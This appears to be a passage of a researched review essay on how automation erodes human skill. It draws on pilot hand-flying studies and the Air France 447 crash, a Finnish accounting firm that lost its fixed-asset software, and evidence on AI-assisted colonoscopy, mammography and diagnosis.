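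An earlier paper on 57 pilots, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared the two extreme groups, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers, with the licensing limit of one dot on the display to either side of the path. Seven of the 27 captains and two of the 30 first officers went outside it. Those numbers are small, but the captains' typical deviation was also more than twice as large as the first officers'. All of these pilots had four simulator sessions a year, which evidently did not make up for the lack of daily practice.

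The captains in that comparison were also about 20 years older. Age is a less likely explanation of the 2016 result, because the short-haul captains were older on average than the long-haul first officers and fleet was still the best predictor. The effect of the aircraft is harder to rule out, because every long-haul pilot flew the A340 simulator, and an A340 weighs over four times as much as an A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, so the researchers think pilots can fly both with similar precision, but the study didn't have the same pilots fly both. Flying style may also explain some of the difference, since long-haul pilots more often left small deviations uncorrected, although they were told to fly as accurately as possible.

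Casner and colleagues describe hand-flying skills as largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hörmann conclude that they erode. Both can be right because they used different standards. On the approach, Casner's team counted a pilot as off the path only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and Hörmann measured every deviation. A long-haul pilot who strayed twice as far as a short-haul colleague, but never to the end of the scale, would show eroded skill only by Haslbeck and Hörmann's measure. Casner's team did describe the hand flying as somewhat rusty, and their pilots were paid volunteers, who may be more skilled than average.

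The studies also had different designs. Casner's team compared two kinds of skill in the same people, while Haslbeck and Hörmann compared groups on one kind and did not test navigation or fault-finding, so their finding doesn't contradict Casner's view that the thinking tasks suffer more. Decline in those tasks is probably more dangerous, because a pilot can see the needle move when drifting off the beam but may get no signal after forgetting the next step.

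Pilots may not notice their own loss of skill. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen reports that 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline licence. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues report that these pilots had rated their own skills higher than their flying justified.

### Four and a half minutes over the Atlantic

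On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots who had made three landings between them in the previous 30 days. French investigators reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders.

1. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls.
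2. He pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed. His colleague said they had lost the speeds, but neither of them called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed.
3. The colleague told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft went on climbing.
4. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The copilot selected take-off power and pulled the nose up again.
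5. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain came back at about 2:11:42, it was losing around 10,000 feet a minute.
6. The recordings ended at 2:14:28. Everyone on board died. Neither copilot had ever mentioned the stall warning.

The original fault made the airspeed on each display wrong for about a minute at most, and the engines and controls worked throughout. In Casner's experiment, 14 of 16 pilots lowered the nose when the stall warning first went off, so one would not expect every pilot out of practice to react as the crew did.

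Lost skill is only part of the explanation, and perhaps not the largest part. Both copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but neither had trained for it, or for flying by hand, at high altitude, so they had never acquired that skill to begin with. The aircraft's design made things worse. The cockpit displayed no message that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the data it relied on as invalid. When the copilot lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again, as if he had done the wrong thing. The investigators also blamed surprise, and the captain's failure to say clearly who was in charge while he rested.

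A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023 because it found no indisputable causal link between their errors and the crash. In May 2026, however, an appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The trade magazine Airways reports that the court named probe icing and inadequate pilot training among the known risks the companies should have addressed sooner. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

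### Practice, checks and monitoring

Regulators now advise pilots to fly by hand more often. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its circular *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022) in response to persistent "vulnerabilities of flight crew automation management", according to Werfelman's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (2022). The circular covers manual flying, monitoring, and automation management. It encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially whole flights, according to a passage quoted on a pilots' forum (bLizZuE, *AC 120-123*). The circular is still in force, but it gives airlines recommendations and does not itself require any hand flying.

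Casner and colleagues think that steering by hand while following the flight director probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, because a computer still calculates the steering commands. The FAA's advice includes flying with the flight director, autopilot and autothrottle all off. Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest that long-haul pilots could also fly short-haul routes to practise ordinary landings.

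Every pilot takes simulator checks, including those who would never choose to practise. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) lets an airline replace a fixed number of training hours with training and tests based on proficiency. But a check reveals only the weaknesses it tests for. The copilot who was flying Air France 447 had passed a routine check four months earlier. His colleague had flown the outward leg to Rio because he needed recent practice to stay qualified on the aircraft, but an ordinary flight gives no practice in recovering from a stall. The investigators therefore recommended regular, compulsory exercises in recognising and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude.

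Better monitoring would keep pilots thinking about navigation without taking the automation away, but it may be the hardest remedy to achieve. Casner and colleagues question whether people can get much better at concentrating on a system that seldom fails. The operators Bainbridge described had the same difficulty.

### Safer flying and what aviation can measure

Airline flying became much safer over the decades in which automation spread. Engines, weather forecasts, warning systems and crew training also improved, so automation explains only part of the change. But whatever skill pilots lost did not cancel out these gains, and an airline that made its crews fly everything by hand would probably have more accidents. The case for practicing manual flying rests on the rare flights when the automation stops working.

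Loss of skill is unusually easy to detect in aviation. Examiners can measure how far a pilot strays from the correct path, and the licensing limit is the same for a captain with 15,000 hours as for a new first officer. A jurist's ruling can't be scored that way. Pilots also have to keep passing checks, which show the airline how well they fly unassisted. After a crash, investigators publish their findings even if they embarrass the airline or the manufacturer. Evidence can be recovered long after the crash, as when searchers retrieved Air France 447's recorders from the ocean floor after almost two years.

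This system works less well for mistakes that do no harm. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before 2009 and repeatedly failed to follow the procedure for it. The airline, Airbus and the regulators believed the procedure was enough to control the risk, because those flights stayed close to their intended paths and the crews' reports were often vague. They concentrated on the probes, and Air France fitted a new model to its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

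## An accounting team after its software was withdrawn

A Finnish accounting firm withdrew software its staff relied on, and found out how well they could work without it only when clients began asking about errors. Airlines, by contrast, can use a simulator to check whether their pilots still fly well by hand.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added more interviews and a theory of how the skill disappeared. Neither paper names the firm, which has almost 1,000 employees. In November 2016, the researchers were asking accountants how they felt about automation when three of them said they were struggling with a task that software used to do. The researchers followed this up until September 2020 and held 25 interviews,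 almost 25 hours in all, with 16 people: 13 of the firm's accountants and managers, two managers from the software's maker, and an official of the national association of accounting firms. Only four of the 16 had experienced the loss of skill themselves.

### The task and the software

A company's fixed assets are things it keeps for years, such as buildings, machinery and cars. Accountants spread the cost of each one over several years, which they call depreciation. In Finland, each year's amount can differ between the company's accounts and its tax return. For example, a company might write off €10,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts but claim only €6,000 for tax, leaving €4,000 "on the shelf" to claim in a later year. Unless somebody tracks that difference for every asset, the two sets of figures diverge, and after a few years it is hard to trace where the gap began. The law gives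 little practical guidance, so accountants learn this mainly by doing it.

The accountants did much of this work by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. The program followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, as Rinta-Kahila (2024) explains in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* An accountant entered what an asset had cost and how to depreciate it, and the program calculated everything else. It produced a report laid out like the tax office's form, along with answers to questions the office was likely to ask. When the law changed, the maker updated the program.

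The accountants trusted the software, and they had good reason to. Their exchanges with the tax office over mistakes and unclear entries had been frequent, but almost stopped once they began using it.

### What happened after the switch

1. In 2015 senior managers decided to run everything on one accounting system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.
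2. The accountants asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not list everything the old program had done. One of them remembered talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm chose to leave out. It was the function that allocated the depreciation differences.
3. One accountant, the "key user", had been responsible for keeping the team's knowledge of fixed assets up to date. This person disliked the decision and soon left.
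4. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had allocated the differences since the switch.
5. The firm called in consultants from the program's maker, who traced the differences and produced correct reports. According to one accountant, the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.
6. The accountants relearned the work, and by the middle of 2017 they were clearly getting better at it.

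The accountants had forgotten how to do some of the calculations and didn't know that one of them was necessary. Amy (the papers use invented names) said they "kind of didn't even know" what the program had been doing, or that somebody ought to be doing it. An accountant can look up a forgotten method but has no reason to look for a step they have never heard of. This ignorance also affected the decision to switch, because only someone who understood the task could have told the managers what they would lose.

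Amy's colleague Sue had lost a skill she used when she worked on fixed assets by hand before 2008. Amy had not done that work, so she had mostly never acquired the skill. The 2023 article calls both cases "skill erosion". As people like Sue retire, a team is left with people like Amy, and Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants.

### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues divide the accountants' work into three parts, and found that they had stopped paying attention to each one.

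| Part of the work | What the program did | What the accountants stopped doing | Help they could have used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the steps | Calculated and allocated depreciation | Asking how it reached its figures | A help function that showed its reasoning |
| Keeping knowledge current | Applied changes in tax law | Learning the new rules | Training sessions and an updated manual |
| Checking the result | Produced a finished tax report | Examining reports before filing them | Statements that supported the figures |

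The explanation they offer is a loop, adapted from the management writer Peter Senge, who described how a quick remedy can weaken a slower and better one. Someone who treats tiredness with coffee, for example, may never get round to sleeping more. For the individual accountant, the loop works as follows:

1. The task is tedious, so she leaves it to the program.
2. The program does it well, so she stops worrying about it.
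3. She pays less attention to the steps, learns less about the law and checks the reports less carefully.
4. Her skill declines, and the task becomes harder for her to do by hand.
5. She has more reason than before to leave it to the program.

She doesn't notice the fourth step because the task is harder only when done by hand, which she never does. The tax office couldn't notice it either. When officials queried a report, another accountant, Mary, copied the program's suggested answer into her reply, so they were checking the program's report against its own explanation. If the program had applied a rule incorrectly, the report and the explanation might both have been wrong in the same way.

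There is no sign that the program ever produced a wrong report. Everyone the researchers asked remembered it as reliable, so the case provides only indirect evidence on whether the accountants would have caught one. They probably would have missed it. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports, but their team leader, John, said that if the program showed a certain way to report something, they did not question it.

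The interviews support the third step best, since the accountants themselves describe tuning out in training and filing reports without reading them. They are weaker evidence that reliance kept growing as skill declined, because they began after the program was withdrawn, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't say when the skill was lost. Lack of practice might also explain much of the loss. An accountant who studied every explanation the program offered, but never did a calculation herself, might still have become slow and unsure.

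The two explanations suggest different remedies. If inattention caused the loss of skill, accountants could keep their skill by following the program closely, but if lack of practice caused it, they would need to do some cases by hand. This case doesn't show which was responsible, because the accountants stopped practising and stopped paying attention during the same years. It suggests that having software offer explanations isn't enough, since the accountants rarely used the help function even though it was one keypress away. The researchers think the function may even have encouraged reliance, because the accountants knew they could get an explanation if they needed one.

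### Who held the firm's knowledge

A firm can lose knowledge even if no employee forgets anything. In *Organizational learning research*, Argote (2011) explains that an organisation has learned something only when other members can still use it after the person who learned it leaves. The organisation can store the knowledge in tools, routines, or networks of people who know whom to ask.

This firm relied on a program and one employee for its knowledge of fixed assets. It lost both within a short time, leaving the program's maker as the best remaining source. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* distinguishes deliberate from accidental forgetting, and warns that companies waste money when they have to reinvent or buy back what they once knew. The firm accidentally lost the knowledge in the program when it chose to get rid of it. It then paid consultants for some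 of that knowledge and had its staff relearn the rest.

The 2023 article describes a second loop, involving the managers. The program saved time, so the firm did better. Because the firm was doing well, managers saw no need to require training, and accountants who didn't have to train paid even less attention. Only the key user had to attend outside courses. The firm encouraged the others to attend but never assessed what they knew about fixed assets.

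The managers could see the hours saved and the lack of complaints, but both would have been the same whether or not the accountants understood the reports. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) quotes a hospital administrator with a similar view of medical AI: "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" Carol, the head of the accounting centre, knew the subject well. After the switch, she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report had come from, and the accountant said they came from the program's report.

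Better-trained accountants would have solved only part of the problem. If Sue had kept all her skill, the firm would have depended on her instead of the key user. The team could have learned about the missing allocations from written instructions, even if everyone was out of practice. The key user's duties included documentation, but what existed was evidently inadequate, because the team had to write new manuals after the errors came to light.

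### Relearning the work

The accountants pleaded with the firm to add the old functions to the new system. At first the managers refused, saying the accountants should have this knowledge themselves. In Lambiotte's model, people who rely on AI return to independent work only if the AI's value falls very low. These accountants still valued their program highly, but they returned to independent work because their managers had taken it away.

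The accountants could still open the old program offline and look at past clients' records. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how the team copied the program's tax report into a spreadsheet, worked out how it had reached its figures, and compared these with their own new calculations. The accountants also studied the regulations and solved difficult cases together. The firm ran workshops and sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses, which it now made compulsory.

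Without the old records, the relearning would have been much harder. But if the program had always treated one kind of asset wrongly, the accountants could have copied the error and learned it as the correct procedure. They could check the program's method independently against the regulations and the courses.

Recovery also took a lot of time. Sue had mainly done general accounting with some fixed-asset work, but after the switch she spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked. The accounting manager was frustrated by the decision to drop the program, yet called the result "a good return to the roots", because the team now had to understand the figures. Rinta-Kahila reports that the manager still considered the program highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but expected the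 accountants to try to solve problems within the team before going to their leader.

Nobody measured how much skill the accountants regained. They said the process had become clearer and that they no longer had to look everything up. This is good evidence that they improved, but it doesn't show whether Sue was as skilled as she had been in 2008.

### How far to trust one firm's story

The researchers had no record of how well anyone did this work before 2008 and tested nobody afterwards, so they had to rely on memory. Some of the dates are uncertain. The 2018 paper says the firm used the program for over a decade, while the 2023 article says seven years. The 2018 paper also says nobody allocated the differences for two years, but quotes an accountant who remembered noticing after one.

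In 2017 the interviewers were careful not to mention skill erosion unless the accountant did. By 2020 their list of questions included why the program had reduced the accountants' ability to handle complex cases. At the end they explained their interpretation and asked whether it was right. People who agree with an explanation they have just heard add little support to it. Four people at two other accounting companies also read a summary of the theory and found it convincing, but their agreement has the same weakness. They confirmed that the theory made sense to practitioners, not that the same thing had happened at their firms.

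At the same time, the new system lacked a function, the key user left, and the accountants suddenly had much more manual work. A skilled team might have struggled too, but it would probably have known that the differences needed allocating, so Amy's admission is the best evidence of missing skill in the case.

The researchers came across the firm by luck. Penttinen told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*, that organisations are usually reluctant to talk about their failures. Firms that dropped similar software without trouble would have had less to report, and firms that still use theirs may not know that they have a problem. The case shows that a team can lose a skill over years without noticing, but not how often this happens. The 2018 paper suggests comparing similar firms that kept the same program with firms that dropped it,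 which would give a better idea of how common the problem is.

### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) generalises from cases like this one. He uses "AI debris" for whatever persists in an organisation after it withdraws an AI system, including the loss of expertise, and writes that the system's absence "does not restore the human capacity it displaced".

The accounting case supports this, since the skill came back only after about two years of work. But Frimpong's paper is conceptual and adds almost no new evidence. For this point it relies on the 2018 study and on older research on automation, including Bainbridge's. One of his two examples is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and he admits that no public evidence shows how it affected recruiters' judgement afterwards. The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped tax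 officials wrongly accuse thousands of families of fraud. Official inquiries documented the harm to those families and to trust in the government, but Frimpong cites nothing about whether officials had lost any skill.

More usefully, he proposes that auditors ask whether staff could competently do the pre-AI task today without the system. He wants organisations to answer this when they withdraw a system, using interviews, training assessments and reviews of decisions. He doubts that many would volunteer to document their own failures, so he would have regulators or large customers require them to.

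The accounting firm would have done better to check whether its accountants could work without the program before it was withdrawn. In any year before 2015, it could have asked an accountant to prepare one client's report by hand and compared it with the program's. Penttinen and his co-author Ruissalo recommend regular audits in which employees justify the system's output, and exercises without automation, though the 2023 article leaves testing these measures to future research.

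## Colonoscopy and other diagnosis with and without AI

From late 2021, four Polish clinics used AI to help find growths in the bowel on some days but not on others. Unlike the Finnish accounting firm, they regularly had their staff work without the software while it was still available. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) counted what the doctors found without AI.

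### Adenomas and the software that marks them

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the tube back. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, which are removable growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients has a rate of 28%, whether the doctor finds one or five in each of those patients.

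A doctor's adenoma detection rate predicts patients' cancer risk, though it doesn't show how many adenomas the doctor missed, since nobody knows how many the patients had. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 136 gastroenterologists whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each additional percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of cancer among their patients. European and American specialist societies set a minimum rate of 25%.

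Detection software analyses the camera image as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining of the colon. The doctor then decides whether the marked spot is a real growth and what to do about it. The software can't mark a polyp hidden behind a fold, so the doctor still has to bring the whole lining into view.

Randomised trials show that AI software helps doctors find more adenomas during colonoscopy. Across 44 trials, the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without. When doctors examined the same patients twice, they missed 16.1% of adenomas with the software and 35.3% without. Most of the additional adenomas were tiny ones that seldom become cancer. Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the proportion of patients with an advanced growth rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. *Human-machine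 collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors using the software also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which does little to prevent cancer. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancers or deaths. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on whether to use it.

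### Fewer adenomas on the days without AI

The Polish clinics were taking part in a trial, and their equipment switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues used only the colonoscopies done without AI, comparing the three months before the AI arrived with about three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience.

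Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four clinics, and only four of the doctors improved.

The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before (0.062) as after (0.063), and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. So they were probably missing mainly small growths, though there were too few advanced ones for a modest decline in detection to show.

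### What else could explain the fall

Patients were not randomised between the two periods, and the groups differed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89). But researchers can adjust only for recorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Zhou thinks some of the difference between the groups probably remained after adjustment.

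Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The clinics used the freed time for patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might have tired or hurried the doctors. But they may not have been much busier, because the additional patients replaced screening patients, whom the study had not counted. The new patients are a bigger concern, because people who had been waiting may have had less serious symptoms and fewer adenomas.

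In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived. If the only change had been that doctors got worse at working alone, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4%, judging by the trials. Both second-period rates would be lower if the patients had fewer adenomas, or if doctors searched less carefully even with the AI on. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% is also small enough to be chance.

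Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect from these figures that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors who were used to it did worse than normal when they had to work without it. Zhou replies that to judge this, one would have to know whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had been using it at other times.

Chance may also explain part of the fall. The clinic with the highest starting rate (39.7%) had the largest drop (12.1 points), and a rate that is unusually high for three months often falls closer to its average in the next three.

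Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who kept this habit on a day without AI would find fewer adenomas but could still recognise every one she looked at. This habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The time each doctor spent inspecting the bowel might have shown whether they were searching less thoroughly, but the researchers had no record of it.

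*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, interprets the change more favourably as "skill reallocation". With the AI detecting polyps, doctors might spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. This is possible, but the study measured neither activity. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials.

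### Thirteen endoscopists in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

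| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Afterwards, the group's rate stayed above its starting level by about half of that gain, almost entirely because some doctors did more of the work in the last phase than others. Three of the seven, all with below-average starting rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase. If every doctor had repeated their own first-phase rate, the group's rate in the last phase would have been 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues' analysis allows for such differences between doctors and finds almost no lasting change (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34).

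For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Given a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a final rate between about 23% and 31%. The low end would be a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The Polish interval ran from 0.53 to 0.89, so a true odds ratio of 0.8, for example, would fit both studies. Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial to detect a change of five percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller loss.

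The trial was also a weak test of reliance on AI, because the experienced doctors detected no more polyps with the software than without it. Some found its sound alerts disturbing. Doctors who get so little from a tool have probably not come to depend on it, and they would lose little when it is taken away.

The Polish and Norwegian researchers also counted different growths. The Polish researchers counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size, while the Norwegians counted polyps that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm. A doctor who stopped noticing 3 mm adenomas would have a lower detection rate by the Polish measure but not by the Norwegian one. Since the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, both results are consistent with a loss that affects only small growths.

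Timing could matter as well. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian clinics had removed it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish conditions and counts against this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a hospital where they had installed the software in half of the endoscopy rooms for three years. Detection rates did not decline in the rooms without it. Doctors who started with high rates improved, though they might have done so anyway with three more years of experience. The editorial *Long-term learning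 and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

Doctors may also miss dangerous growths more often while using AI, even if the overall detection rate does not show it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the boxes the AI draws around trivial growths distract doctors from dangerous ones. But the study was not randomised, so the patients in those rooms may have had more cancers.

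### Doctors who trained with AI

AI can make a beginner's results look like an expert's. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) reports that at an Austrian hospital, trainees using AI software found adenomas in 42.9% of patients and experts using it found them in 39.8%. In earlier years, trainees without the software found them in 21.5%. A supervisor who saw only the results with AI could not tell whether the trainees had learned to find adenomas without it.

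Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared how well doctors who had trained with and without AI performed colonoscopies unaided. Three doctors in Krakow had learned with the software and three without, and each had done at least 500 supervised procedures. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The relative difference was larger for sessile lesions, which doctors easily overlook. The AI-trained doctors found these in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the others.

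This is the opposite of a failure to acquire the skill. The software may have taught trainees what to look for by pointing it out hundreds of times. They also seem to have inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, although the times were missing for 38% of patients. But the result is less firm than it looks with 6,000 patients, because only six doctors took part and they were not randomly assigned to their training. Trainees' detection rates can range from 14% to 36%, so one unusually good doctor in a group of three could account for much of the difference.

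### Following the AI when it is wrong

Automation bias can affect doctors who have lost no skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating they believed was from an AI. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

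| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures probably exaggerate the harm, because correct suggestions will have helped the radiologists on the other cases, and real systems make far fewer errors than this invented one.

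A smaller experiment with ten British mammogram readers did compare reading with and without AI. Readers working alone typically caught 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed. With the AI's prompts on the screen, they caught 39% of the same cancers, apparently because they took the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there.

Doctors also do this with human advice. In another experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

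Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to stop them from deferring to its mistakes. A randomised trial gave six written cases, with suggestions from a language model, to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

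### What breast screening gained

Doctors can still benefit from AI, as the largest trial in Sánchez's review shows. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. False alarms did not increase.

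Finding more cancers could be misleading if the AI mainly picked out harmless ones while radiologists missed dangerous ones. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, so AI-supported reading did no worse and may have done better. Interval cancers are a useful check because they include cancers that were missed when the AI and the radiologist agreed that the image was clear.

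The AI evidently helped these radiologists find more cancers than any automation bias made them miss. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, or how well radiologists read alone after using AI. With 44% less reading to do, radiologists may get much less practice unless they take on more patients.

### When it helps to overrule the AI

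Language models did not produce a similar gain in an older trial of diagnosis. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six complicated written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their normal reference sources. Experts graded the reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

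The physicians with GPT-4 would have scored about 16 points higher if they had submitted the answers it gave on its own. The trial did not establish why they did worse. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed good suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. Like the radiologists in the mammography experiment, who followed bad advice too readily, they could not tell well enough when the AI was right.

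Letting a doctor overrule an AI improves the results only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces, and this gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose an AI is right in 92 of 100 cases and a doctor catches and corrects four of its eight errors. She improves the results only if she wrongly overrules it in fewer than four of the 92 cases it got right. If the AI is right in 98 cases, she corrects one error at the same rate, and wrongly overruling it once cancels the gain. Newer models outperform GPT-4, so it would now take fewer wrong objections to cancel out a doctor's corrections than it did in the trial.

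A doctor is more likely to manage this if she knows something the AI doesn't, which is one reason Lange would accept for overruling it. The physicians and GPT-4 had the same information in the written cases, which largely removed this advantage. In a clinic, the doctor can examine the patient and notice that the patient's story doesn't match what she finds. But she also has to decide what to tell the AI, and it may do worse than 92% if she leaves out something important.

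Sánchez suggests that ease of checking also explains why AI helped in breast screening and colonoscopy. A doctor can look at the spot the AI has marked and quickly judge whether anything is there, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Bainbridge made the same point about operators who must judge a computer's decisions. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has tested it directly. It also applies only to what the AI marks, since the doctor has to search the whole image herself to catch a cancer that the AI missed.

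Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. The trial of physicians who had AI training confirms that they can trust AI too much, but it had no group working without AI. Sánchez, whose search ran to August 2026, discusses no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with and without a language model. He chose studies selectively, so there may be others.

### Errors that no single doctor can see

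Some failures become visible only when someone reviews thousands of cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor on the ward could see that an alert was false but had no way to count the patients the program had missed.

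Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, so that they can catch a decline in the doctors' own skill. They also want doctors to practice regularly with the AI off. Adenoma detection rates are too variable to assess doctors individually, as compulsory tests can do for pilots. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 800 unassisted colonoscopies before the change and 800 after it. The busiest doctor in the Norwegian trial did 325 in one phase.

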